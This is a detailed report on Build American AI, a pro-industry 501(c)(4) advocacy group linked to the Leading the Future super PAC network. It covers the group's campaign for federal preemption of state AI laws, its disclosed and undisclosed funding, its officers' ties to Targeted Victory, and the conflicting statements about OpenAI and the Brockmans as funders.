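# Build American AI: its founding, nonprofit structure and ties to the Leading the Future super PAC

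## How Build American AI was founded and what it was set up to do

Build American AI is a US advocacy nonprofit that campaigns for one federal set of rules on artificial intelligence instead of separate state rules. Since August 2026 it has also campaigned for data centers. It became public in October 2025 as an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political spending network that AI investors and executives had launched two months earlier. The network said it launched with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

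Leading the Future has given money to Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. Transformer reported in *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* that it is unknown whether any AI companies or executives have also contributed directly. It is also unclear how independent the nonprofit is from the super PAC, and critics doubt that the supporters Build American AI counts amount to a popular movement.

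A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates. It must name its donors and, as SiliconANGLE explained in *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025), may not give to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a tax-exempt "social welfare" nonprofit that may lobby without limit and do some election work, and it generally need not name its donors publicly. Issue advertising promotes a policy without asking people to vote for or against a candidate. Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject.

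### State AI laws and the attempts to override them

With no general federal law on AI, several states wrote their own. California and New York went furthest in regulating the largest developers. Both moved to require AI companies to adopt safety measures, according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*. New York's RAISE Act passed the state legislature in 2025. One of its sponsors, state assemblyman Alex Bores, then ran for Congress.

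Republicans in Congress tried that year to block state AI laws with a moratorium in the large budget bill that President Trump wanted. The Senate Commerce Committee argued that no single state should set AI rules for the whole country, and that conflicting state laws put the American lead over China at risk. Its revised version made certain federal funds conditional on states not enforcing their AI laws. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Republicans tried again in the autumn, looking for a must-pass bill that could carry similar language, but that attempt also failed.

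Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* says the order directed White House officials to draft recommendations for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the matter went back to Congress.

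Leading the Future launched eight weeks after the 99 to 1 Senate vote, and Build American AI launched during the second attempt. The network's launch announcement doesn't mention the vote, and the connection rests on timing and subject. Still, such a lopsided defeat may explain why an industry with ready access to the White House might want a separate operation aimed at legislators and their voters.

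### From the August release to the November campaign

Leading the Future planned its nonprofit side before giving it a public name. The network's launch release of August 25, 2025, which Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership*, described a "structured ecosystem" of federal and state super PACs and 501(c)(4) organizations. The super PACs would make independent expenditures in primary and general elections, spending for or against candidates without coordinating with any campaign. The nonprofits would develop policy, produce legislative scorecards, organize grassroots support and run rapid response against what the network called misinformation and "anti-innovation narratives". Operations would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and spread nationally during 2026.

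The release named Zac Moffatt, founder of the Republican digital firm Targeted Victory, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to senior Democrats, as leaders of the whole network. It listed no separate leaders for the nonprofits. Fortune (2025) reported the next day that the network would support politicians of both parties and align with the views of David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and crypto, who favored leaving the industry largely free to act.

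On October 29, 2025, Axios published the first report to name Build American AI, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. It called the group an offshoot of Leading the Future and described much the same division of labor as in August. The super PAC would put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterms, and the new group would run issue advertising for the industry's legislative agenda in Congress and the states. A person familiar with the plans told Axios that the group would spend eight figures on advertising by the spring. Moffatt and Vlasto, the super PAC's two heads, said the group would "expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups". Their speaking for the nonprofit at its first appearance is good evidence that they helped create it, but weaker evidence about who has run it since.

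The group made its public debut on October 29, but the date of its legal creation is harder to establish. *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, published by the AI policy news site Transformer, cites company filings for the name of the group's legal president, Jill Barclay, but doesn't give the state or date of incorporation. The group may therefore have legally existed before its debut.

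Build American AI launched its first large campaign on November 24. CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* reported that the group would use television, digital and social media advertising to press Congress for a national AI policy that overrides state laws. A memo shared with CNBC set a target of 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices that week. CNBC identified Nathan Leamer as the group's executive director, and he said it had built a platform for Americans excited about AI to engage their members of Congress. The timing suited the second attempt to preempt state laws. Several people familiar with the talks told CNBC that the plan was to insert language into a must-pass spending bill. Six days before the launch, Trump had called online for "one Federal Standard". That same day, Leamer had posted a picture of himself at the White House, where he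 said he was discussing a national framework.

Reporters treated Build American AI and the super PAC as one operation, and the people they quoted had given them reason to. CNBC attributed the campaign's $10 million to the super PAC and described Build American AI as "the PAC's advocacy arm", though the nonprofit's director spoke for the campaign. CNBC did not explain whether the $10 million was the eight-figure advertising budget that Axios had reported in October or an addition to it. Gizmodo used the same wording as CNBC. The following month, Transformer called the nonprofit "affiliated", putting the word in quotation marks.

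The group soon took up other jobs on the August list. It sent candidates a questionnaire on AI policy, which Transformer saw as a possible first step towards scoring them. By February 2026 it had announced more than 500,000 supporters. Axios reported in *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) that they were calling congressional offices, signing petitions and writing letters, but not donating.

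### Why the network wanted both a super PAC and a nonprofit

When Leading the Future launched in August, the Wall Street Journal reported that it hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a super PAC network the cryptocurrency industry had used in the 2024 elections to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones. Vlasto was also Fairshake's spokesman. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, noted that both efforts paired super PACs with 501(c)(4) groups and planned candidate scorecards. By February 2026, Bloomberg Government was describing the AI donors' effort in similar terms in *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026).

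Fairshake relied on politicians' fear of losing their seats. Transformer reported in *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* that it helped candidates who favored crypto and ran well-funded attacks on those who did not. Many of its advertisements never mentioned crypto because their aim was to hurt an opponent. Transformer reported that Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $135 million in 2024, while CNBC later gave a figure of $200 million. Fairshake won almost all the races it entered. The next Congress passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. The races Fairshake stayed out of may have mattered as much, if other candidates softened their positions to avoid becoming targets, but that effect is difficult to measure.

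A super PAC must name its donors, so opponents can always answer its advertisements by pointing to the billionaires who paid for them. The crypto industry partly addressed this problem with Stand With Crypto, a 501(c)(4) created by the exchange Coinbase. The group gave candidates letter grades on crypto policy, set up local chapters whose members wrote to and called their representatives, and visited the Capitol at least four times to argue for policies that Coinbase and other Fairshake donors also wanted. In Transformer's account, few of these "advocates" became effective organizers, and there was never a significant bloc of crypto voters. Still, the group made it harder for politicians to dismiss the industry without seeming to dismiss constituents, and reporters who doubted that crypto voters existed had to mention the group's numbers to the contrary.

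The same arrangement is more useful in AI, where voters of both parties resent the influence of rich technology executives. A 501(c)(4) can lobby openly while Congress is in session, advertise between elections, and present ordinary supporters as the face of a policy, all without disclosing its donors. The super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on the elections themselves. The August release described the benefit as "maximum flexibility". Leading the Future's main opponent, Public First Action, has a comparable structure. It is a nonprofit with several PACs that favors stronger AI regulation. It does not disclose its donors either, although the AI company Anthropic has disclosed its own $20 million gift.

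Build American AI has closer ties to its super PAC than Stand With Crypto, its model, had to Fairshake. According to Transformer, the two crypto groups often worked in alignment but had no formal connection. Leading the Future announced its nonprofits and super PACs in a single release, under the same two leaders, and has funded Build American AI directly. This probably makes the two organizations easier to run together, but it also makes it harder to present the nonprofit as a movement that arose on its own.

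### The case for a national standard, and the question of its contents

Build American AI's fullest public argument is in a letter to Congress that Leamer signed in January 2026 with representatives of more than 40 other organizations, most of them free-market or conservative groups. The signatories, including Independent Women (2026), which published the letter, asked for "a targeted federal approach that temporarily preempts certain state laws" on AI while Congress writes a lasting framework. They argued that because AI systems operate across state borders, a few large states can in effect set rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. They also argued that companies pass the cost of complying with many different rules on to consumers, and that these costs protect incumbents because large firms can absorb them and startups often cannot. They added that a country that slows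 its own developers in this way loses ground to its rivals.

The group's ads have urged supporters to help the industry "beat China" and keep AI jobs "here at home". Leamer has also made an optimistic case, saying in February 2026 that leading the world in AI becomes more appealing to Americans as they learn what it could do for their everyday lives.

Not all opponents reject a national standard. Bores said on the day of the November launch that he strongly agreed there should eventually be one. He objected to stopping the states from acting before the federal government has solved the problem. If Congress blocks state laws and then fails to agree on a replacement, the rules specific to AI disappear. The signatories of the January letter answered that preemption would be temporary and that existing laws and federal agencies would still cover AI. But they did not say how long preemption would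 last or which state laws it would affect, and the strength of their answer depends on both.

Transformer wrote in the spring of 2026 that Build American AI and its affiliates had "never presented concrete details" of the national AI standard they wanted. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, called "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for blocking the enforcement of state AI laws. In some advertisements, Build American AI told viewers that Congress must act now, which a person worried about AI could easily take as a call for stricter rules. Apart from the privacy policy, the only mention of regulation that Transformer could find on the group's website was in a template letter asking legislators to clear away "unnecessary regulations".

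Moore (2026) reports in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* that Build American AI applauded the December executive order. That order led to the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026), released on March 20. The framework covers seven areas, including child protection, intellectual property, free speech and the preemption of certain state AI laws. States could still enforce general laws that protect children, and Congress would speed up permits for AI infrastructure while ensuring that new data centers do not raise household electricity bills. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the proposal would shield AI companies from liability and let some escape federal rules through a "sandbox", a program of regulatory exemptions. Its president, Brad Carson, called this "Mad Max for the AI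 industry", MacKenzie reported in *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*. Carson also leads Public First Action, a direct rival of the network.

Congress has also had a bipartisan draft to debate since June 4, when Representative Jay Obernolte's office published *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). A month later Vlasto told CNBC, for *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), that Leading the Future wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI". He denied that the network opposed state laws as such and cited its support for New York's RAISE Act. The network supported the final version, after Governor Kathy Hochul had secured weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties that brought it closer to California's law. This example is probably the best available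 guide to the network's position, and it suggests that the network will accept some duties on large developers if they are light and much the same everywhere. That is an inference from one state law, and neither Vlasto's remarks nor the January letter set out what a federal statute should require of AI companies or who should enforce it.

The group has been more specific about data centers. When it opened its data center campaign on August 31, 2026, it named Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models for other states and endorsed Texas Governor Greg Abbott's position that companies should pay for the infrastructure they use, Axios reported in *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

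## What the law and public filings reveal about its money

When Build American AI launched its data center campaign on August 31, 2026, it had about $50 million on hand, Axios reported. Public filings show the source of no more than $500,000 of that, a single gift from Leading the Future. The group has not said who gave the rest.

### What each kind of group has to disclose

To qualify for its tax exemption, a 501(c)(4) must be "primarily engaged in activities that promote social welfare", according to a 1981 ruling by the IRS, the federal tax authority. Supporting or opposing candidates does not count as social welfare, but a group may do some of it. Aprill (2019) noted in *Examining the Landscape of 501c4 Social Welfare Organizations* that the IRS has never officially defined a primary activity, which leaves the upper limit on election work unclear. Many tax lawyers consider election spending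 safe if it is less than half of a group's total spending.

The IRS does sometimes deny a group tax-exempt status. In *Determination Letter 202022009* (2020), it rejected a group that put its political activity at less than a third of its spending. The IRS estimated that the figure was about 60 percent of direct spending. It found that many of the group's communications named candidates, appeared close to the election and were not tied to any scheduled vote on legislation. By that reasoning, an "issue" advertisement can count as election work for tax purposes even if it never asks for a vote.

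Every 501(c)(4) must file an annual return with the IRS that the public may inspect. Small groups may file a shorter version, but Build American AI has enough money that it must file the full Form 990. The form shows total income and spending, the names and pay of officers and directors, the best-paid contractors, and grants to other organizations. It does not show the public who gave the money. Information about large contributors goes on a separate schedule, which is closed to the public when a 501(c)(4) files it, according to BCLP's *Possible Revisions to Section 501(c)(4)*, a law firm's note from about 2012. Under a 2020 Treasury rule, these groups no longer routinely give donors' names even to the IRS, though they must keep them in their own records.

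The form is due four and a half months after a group's tax year ends, and a group can get a six-month extension by asking. If Build American AI uses the calendar year, its 2025 return was due in May 2026, or in mid-November with an extension. That return would cover only the group's first months. The 2026 return, which should show much more of the money, would not be due until May 2027 and could arrive as late as November 2027.

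No Form 990 or IRS determination letter for Build American AI appears to be public so far, so the evidence for its 501(c)(4) status comes from news reports and the network's own description of its nonprofits. This is not suspicious in itself, because a new 501(c)(4) must notify the IRS on Form 8976 within 60 days but can operate without asking the agency to confirm its status. The IRS's *Determination Letter 202402015* (2024) concerned a group that had sent neither the notice nor an application. The group filed returns as a 501(c)(4) until an audit found that its main activity was promoting one candidate.

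Super PACs work under much stricter rules. They must file reports with the FEC, the agency that oversees federal campaign finance. The reports must name every donor who gives more than $200 in a calendar year, with the date and amount. They must also list payments above $200 to any one recipient and state what each was for.

A nonprofit comes under FEC rules when it pays for certain kinds of election advertising itself. According to NOTUS, it can discuss a candidate's record on AI without reporting to the FEC if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". But if it spends more than $10,000 a year on television and radio advertisements that name a federal candidate within 30 days before a primary or 60 days before a general election, it has to report them. Even then, and even when it openly asks for votes, it generally has to name only donors who gave for that kind of purpose, so someone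 who writes a large check for the group's general work can stay anonymous.

### From named donors to Build American AI

Greg Brockman and his wife Anna each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million on September 12, 2025, according to the super PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025. On October 9, the super PAC sent $500,000 to Build American AI at a post office box in Seattle and recorded the payment as a "donation". Anyone can therefore follow money from a named person to the super PAC and on to the nonprofit.

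The super PAC pools its donations, so nobody can say whose money made up the $500,000. This matters little, because only the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz ($25 million) and the AI search company Perplexity ($100,000) had given anything by October 9. Build American AI could receive money by that date, almost three weeks before it first appeared in the press, which supports the view that it existed before its public debut.

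Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's firm gave the super PAC $50 million in two equal payments. The first arrived on August 22, 2025. The second arrived on February 11, 2026, according to Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March. The filing attributes half of each payment to each man. A complaint to the FEC by the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, counts the same $50 million twice by listing $25 million from each founder "as well as" $50 million from the firm. The filing lists the Brockmans' gifts as personal, and whether OpenAI itself has helped fund the network remains in dispute.

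The filing shows that Leading the Future gave Build American AI $500,000, and Transformer found the same figure in FEC data. NOTUS's wording causes similar confusion about this gift. It wrote that Leading the Future gave "$5 million each" to its two super PACs "and the advocacy arm Build American AI", which most readers would take to mean that the nonprofit also received $5 million.

Leading the Future's other gifts went to political committees. In the table below, the entries up to March 2026 come from the two filings, and those for the second quarter come from Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

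| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 9, 2025 | Build American AI | $500,000 |
| December 15, 2025 | Think Big (Democratic races) | $5 million |
| December 15, 2025 | American Mission (Republican races) | $5 million |
| February 24, 2026 | Think Big | $5 million |
| February 24, 2026 | American Mission | $5 million |
| March 4, 2026 | American Mission Florida (state races) | $3 million |
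| April to June 2026 | Think Big | $10 million |
| April to June 2026 | American Mission | $10 million |

Of the $43.5 million in these transfers, Build American AI received a little over 1 percent.

### The rest of the $50 million

The $500,000 gift could account for at most 1 percent of the balance that Build American AI reported in August 2026, and almost certainly accounts for less. Transformer found that by early March the group had already spent between $500,000 and $600,000, at least as much as the gift, just on the advertisements that collected its supporters' names.

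A larger gift later in 2026 is possible, but the super PACs' accounts make one unlikely. Leading the Future began April with $51.1 million, transferred $20 million to Think Big and American Mission, and ended June with $31.5 million. A large payment to Build American AI in those months would have lowered that final balance unless new donations had offset it.

The whole network's accounts offer a rough check on transfers to the nonprofit after June. Outside donors had given the network's federal super PACs about $75.9 million. The Intercept's October 2026 analysis of federal records, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), put Think Big's and American Mission's spending through their main vendors at $38.7 million and the network's remaining cash at $34 million. With the $3 million for Florida and the $500,000 for Build American AI, the total is about $76.2 million.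 The figures' dates do not match exactly, and the sum leaves out interest and some running costs. Still, a transfer of tens of millions of dollars to the nonprofit would probably leave a noticeable gap between the amount raised and this total.

CNBC attributed the network's first big advertising campaign, a $10 million effort in November 2025, to the super PAC, but filings also suggest that the super PAC did not pay for it. Leading the Future reported only about $539,000 in running costs for 2025, most of it for Prusik Partners, a Nevada consulting firm, and the rest for lawyers, compliance advisers and a pollster. It reported about $352,000 more in the first quarter of 2026. It reported no independent expenditures in either period, and it did not fund Think Big and American Mission until three weeks after the campaign began. Those two committees still held nearly all their money at the end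 of 2025.

If the campaign cost close to $10 million, the super PAC did not pay for it directly, and its gift to Build American AI would have covered about a twentieth of the cost. Most likely, other donors were giving to Build American AI, or to another nonprofit in the network, within weeks of its launch. The campaign may also have been smaller than advertised.

None of this identifies the donors. They could be the super PAC's funders giving again without being named, AI companies that prefer not to appear in FEC records, or people with no known connection to the network. Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, a spokesperson for the rival network Public First, told The Intercept in October that "Leading the Future is going dark". The filings are consistent with that claim, since the super PAC's reported donations barely grew after February while the nonprofit built up a large balance. But the claim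 comes from a competitor, and no public record shows a donor moving from the super PAC to the nonprofit.

### Why the announced totals are larger than the filings

Leading the Future has regularly announced more money than its federal filings show. In January 2026 it said that it and its affiliated super PACs and nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in cash, NOTUS reported. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the total in the filings released that day at $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in cash. Nearly all of it was Leading the Future's own. Among its affiliated super PACs, Think Big had received $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway, and American Mission had received $250,000 from a company linked to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir.

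By April the announced total had passed $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Outside gifts to the three federal super PACs then totaled about $75.9 million. The tracker in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* gives $80.8 million, but it appears to count as new money $5 million that Leading the Future passed to Think Big.

That leaves a gap of roughly $74 million in January and $64 million in April. Two factors could explain it, and both probably contribute.

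The network may have counted pledges as money raised. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote that the Brockmans had committed $50 million, twice what the filings show they gave. The totals announced in January and April also suggest this. Andreessen Horowitz put another $25 million into the super PAC during those months, yet the announced total rose by only about $15 million. If both announcements were reasonably exact, the January figure must already have included some of the firm's February gift.

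The other explanation is that the announced totals include nonprofits, which don't report their income to the FEC. Pledges can't explain the difference in cash, because pledged money has not yet been received. If the network described its cash accurately, groups that don't file with the FEC held about $20 million at the end of 2025. Build American AI is the obvious candidate, although the network had announced more than one nonprofit and its state committees may have held some of the money.

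### How an unnamed donor can reach a super PAC

Money can also move from a nonprofit to a super PAC, and then the public learns much less about where it came from. For example, a company could give Build American AI $5 million for its general work, and Build American AI could later give $2 million to Building the Future, the super PAC it announced in August 2026. Building the Future would have to report the $2 million and name Build American AI as the donor. Build American AI's Form 990 would eventually list the $2 million grant, but the company's name would not appear in either public filing.

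The law sets two limits on giving to a super PAC through a nonprofit. Nobody may make a contribution in another person's name, so a donor cannot simply use the nonprofit to pass a check along. The nonprofit must also keep election work, which includes gifts to super PACs, from becoming its primary activity. This is commonly read to mean that election work must stay under half of the nonprofit's spending, so a group that spent $50 million could put almost $25 million into elections.

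No filing so far shows Build American AI doing this. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists no income for Building the Future through September 30, although the committee had spent $2.51 million by December 1. Build American AI may have paid for some or all of that spending, but the tracker does not identify a funder.

The clearest example is Public First Action, a group on the other side of the debate that is also a 501(c)(4). In the second quarter of 2026, it gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, one of its three super PACs, Axios reported. That PAC had spent heavily supporting Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman whom Leading the Future's affiliates opposed.

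*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic, Public First Action's only publicly known donor, required that its money not go toward elections. If Public First Action has respected that condition, the $10 million came from donors whose names are not public.

The two nonprofits are also of similar size. Brad Carson, one of Public First Action's leaders, said in April that it had more than $50 million on hand, about what Build American AI reported four months later. Critics who call Build American AI a "dark money" group, meaning one that spends on politics without revealing its donors, could say much the same of its rival. Slightly less is known about Build American AI's donors, because one large donor to Public First Action has named itself. But Public First Action has already been shown to fund a super PAC, and the available filings show it doing more than Build American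 AI to move undisclosed money into elections.

### The Delaware corporations

The network's super PACs face a separate complaint about whom they pay. Bot Mutiny reported that The Intercept had found the network put more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. American Mission had spent $17.4 million through Summit Ridge Media Group since December 2025, and Think Big had spent $21.3 million through Lantern Production Consultants.

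The Campaign Legal Center had objected to these payments on May 5, 2026, when the sums were smaller. According to its complaint, Think Big had paid Lantern about $6.5 million, or 96.8 percent of its spending, and American Mission had paid Summit Ridge about $4.1 million, or 94.4 percent. Lantern and Summit Ridge both date from October 30, 2025, and use mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. The center could not find a website for either company. American Mission nonetheless reported paying Summit Ridge for work as varied as television advertising, text messages, website services and banking fees.

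From this the Campaign Legal Center concluded that the companies were extensions of the super PACs, which used them to pay other firms, rather than ordinary vendors. A political committee may hire a vendor that uses subcontractors, but the complaint argues that if the vendor is not independent of the committee, the committee must report the firms that do the work. The group's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests a motive. Political consultants usually work for one party, and some may not want their clients to know that they also work for a network that backs both.

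That motive is a guess, and the complaint does not identify any of the hidden firms. The evidence that the two companies are unusual is fairly strong, since a new business with no public presence rarely provides such a range of services to one client. Whether the arrangement breaks the law depends on how independent the companies are, which only their records and contracts could settle. Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics were legal, but it did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. A notice that American Mission (2026) filed on June 10 lists two more payments to Summit Ridge, totaling about $221,000, for advertising and text messages supporting Kevin Hern in Oklahoma.

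The complaint accuses only American Mission, Think Big and their treasurers, one of whom, Josh Vlasto, co-leads Leading the Future. It mentions Build American AI as an affiliated group, and there is no public evidence that any of the nonprofit's money went through the two companies. The FEC could obtain the companies' records in an investigation, but in late October it lacked the quorum it needs to act on complaints.

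## Who runs it, and what they say about who funds and directs it

Nathan Leamer is the executive director of Build American AI and speaks for it in public. Company filings list Jill Barclay as its president. Both used to work for Targeted Victory, a Republican digital consultancy whose founder, Zac Moffatt, leads Leading the Future with Josh Vlasto, a Democratic strategist. The people involved have contradicted one another about whether OpenAI helps fund the nonprofit and whether funders influence its work.

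### The officers and the consultancy

Leamer was a policy adviser to Ajit Pai, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, and vice president of public affairs at Targeted Victory. Moore still named him as Build American AI's executive director on September 3, 2026. Leamer also sits on the board of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy nonprofit that the watchdog Energy and Policy Institute has traced to the Koch political network. A construction trade group paid his small consulting firm more than $150,000 in 2024. That payment came well before the group's data center campaign, though builders have an interest in data centers.

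Much less is known about Barclay, a former managing director at Targeted Victory. Transformer found that she worked on the cryptocurrency industry's campaigns as treasurer of America Forward Now. That group funded Digital Innovation for America, which attacked politicians it saw as skeptical of crypto and reportedly received money from Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer could not reach Barclay, and it is unclear how involved she is in running Build American AI day to day.

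Moffatt was a digital director for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and founded Targeted Victory in 2009. The network's launch release, as reprinted by Georgia CEO, credits the firm with raising more than $2 billion online for its clients. By the end of 2025 Moffatt also had a senior post at Stagwell, the firm's parent company. Vlasto previously worked for Democrats, as press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to New York Governor Andrew Cuomo. He is a partner in the communications firm Bamberger & Vlasto and a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC.

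Logan Dobson, a vice president at Targeted Victory, ran Stand With Crypto, the group that Build American AI resembles most. Josh Arnold, a former Targeted Victory executive, joined Andreessen Horowitz in 2025 and is registered to lobby on AI. The personal ties therefore lead more clearly to Andreessen Horowitz, the network's largest known donor, than to OpenAI. But sharing a former employer is common in Washington and does not prove that anyone is taking instructions.

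### American Resolve

Leamer and Barclay had worked together on a smaller nonprofit. For several years Leamer commented on technology policy as head of the Digital First Project, which called itself a nonprofit. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reported that no such organization legally exists. Leamer replied that it was "a project within American Resolve", a 501(c)(4) that Stephen DeMaura set up in 2022, when he and Leamer were both vice presidents at Targeted Victory.

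Transformer used American Resolve's tax returns to work out where its money went.

| Year | Income | Spending | Paid to Targeted Victory | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $505,000 | $266,405 | $200,405 | 75% |
| 2023 | $547,000 | $399,473 | $344,038 | 86% |

The donors are unknown. American Resolve reported no payroll in 2022 and gave $20,000 that year to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, where both Leamer and DeMaura held positions. Its return for 2024 shows $157,500 in spending without a breakdown. By then Tad Rupp, a partner at Targeted Victory, was running the group and Barclay was its secretary.

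Transformer concluded that American Resolve appeared to be a channel for funding Targeted Victory, the consultancy that had created it. The figures support that account of where the money went, but they do not show how much the firm kept. American Resolve described the payments as "media consulting placement" in 2022 and "media and field services" in 2023, and a firm that places advertisements usually passes much of what it receives on to broadcasters and websites. Transformer also noted that Meta had hired Targeted Victory for a campaign against TikTok, as the Washington Post reported in 2022, and that the Digital First Project ran advertisements against TikTok in early 2023. It gave no evidence that Meta had paid for them.

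Two of Build American AI's officers had worked within an arrangement in which American Resolve, a nonprofit with undisclosed donors, bought most of its services from a firm to which the nonprofit's leaders belonged. This does not establish that Build American AI does the same. American Resolve spent about $666,000 in those two years, little more than 1 percent of what Build American AI had on hand in August 2026. No public record shows whether Build American AI pays Targeted Victory. If it does, Moffatt would have an interest on both sides of the contract. The group's Form 990 could reveal such a contract, unless the payments went through an intermediary.

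Leamer answered Transformer's questions with a statement about the site's backers. He said that Transformer and the people behind it had taken money from, and worked for, groups on an "ideological crusade" against American leadership in AI, including the Tarbell Center, Open Philanthropy and the Center for Effective Altruism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes Transformer. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a large funder of work on AI safety. The Center for Effective Altruism supports a charitable movement in which many people worry about dangerous AI. Transformer printed Leamer's statement with a link to a full list of its own and the Tarbell Center's donors. Leamer did not give Transformer a list of donors to American Resolve, the Digital First Project or Build American AI.

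His complaint gives readers a fair reason to check Transformer's work. They can check these figures, which come from American Resolve's own returns and which Leamer's statement did not dispute. The complaint matters more for the text messages that Leamer later sent to Transformer, which no other outlet had independently obtained when Transformer published them.

### Leamer's texts and the denials

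On May 3, 2026, Leamer told Transformer by text message that he was "funded by four separate entities" for "this project" and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Transformer later asked how he, Moffatt, Vlasto and OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, divided the work. Leamer replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. "They run LTF [Leading the Future] which funds my crew BAAI [Build American AI]," he added. Transformer published both messages in June in *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

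In February, after its rival Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, Lehane told OpenAI staff in a memo that the company would not make similar donations. He said OpenAI was giving to neither political action committees nor 501(c)(4) nonprofits because it wanted to keep control of its political spending, Gold reported for CNN in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*. In May an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the company had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had "not provided funding or any other support to them", according to the newsletter Obsolete. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on May 28 that the money for the super PAC had come from him and his wife personally, Gizmodo reported.

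Employees wanted the company to go further. One told Transformer that staff had pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the company's answer to employees on June 1, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026).

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI said that it had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that any involvement the Brockmans had with Leading the Future was in a personal capacity. It added that it "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations" and that no outside political group spoke for it. It also called on groups that campaign on AI to be honest about whom they represent. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at OpenAI,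 welcomed the post as something that staff could now show to congressional aides. His remark suggests that some people in Washington had assumed the super PAC's positions were the company's.

The post did not mention Build American AI, and its statement about donations left out 501(c)(4) groups, so it did not rule out a gift from OpenAI to the nonprofit. When Transformer asked about Leamer's texts, an OpenAI spokeswoman said that neither OpenAI nor the Brockmans had "donated to or been involved with Build American AI". Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said that neither the super PAC nor any affiliated super PAC or 501(c)(4) had ever received funding from OpenAI. He also said that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made all decisions on candidates, policy and operations.

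### Whose money could Leamer have meant?

It is easier to compare these statements after separating OpenAI's money from the Brockmans' money, and direct gifts to Build American AI from money that went through the super PAC.

| Possible route | Who denies it | What public records show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to Build American AI | OpenAI and Leading the Future | Nothing either way |
| OpenAI to the super PAC, then to Build American AI | OpenAI and Leading the Future | No gift from OpenAI |
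| The Brockmans to Build American AI | OpenAI | Nothing either way |
| The Brockmans to the super PAC, then to Build American AI | Nobody | $25 million in, $500,000 out |

The records nearly rule out the second route. Other named donors account for about $75.85 million of the roughly $75.9 million that outsiders gave the network's federal super PACs, which leaves almost no room for a gift from OpenAI. Leading the Future then reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

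The records confirm the last route, but they don't show how much of the $500,000 originally came from the Brockmans. This route is consistent with the denials, because the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future, which made its own gift to Build American AI. OpenAI's spokeswoman could therefore accurately say that the Brockmans had not donated to the nonprofit, but her answer would mislead anyone who took it to mean that none of their money could have reached the group.

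Leamer's text and the denials are largely consistent if he was using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. Other people use the same shorthand. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes the network as backed by "venture capital and OpenAI money", but the only OpenAI money it lists is the Brockmans' personal gifts. The launch release similarly identified two of the individual backers, Conway and Lonsdale, by their investment firms.

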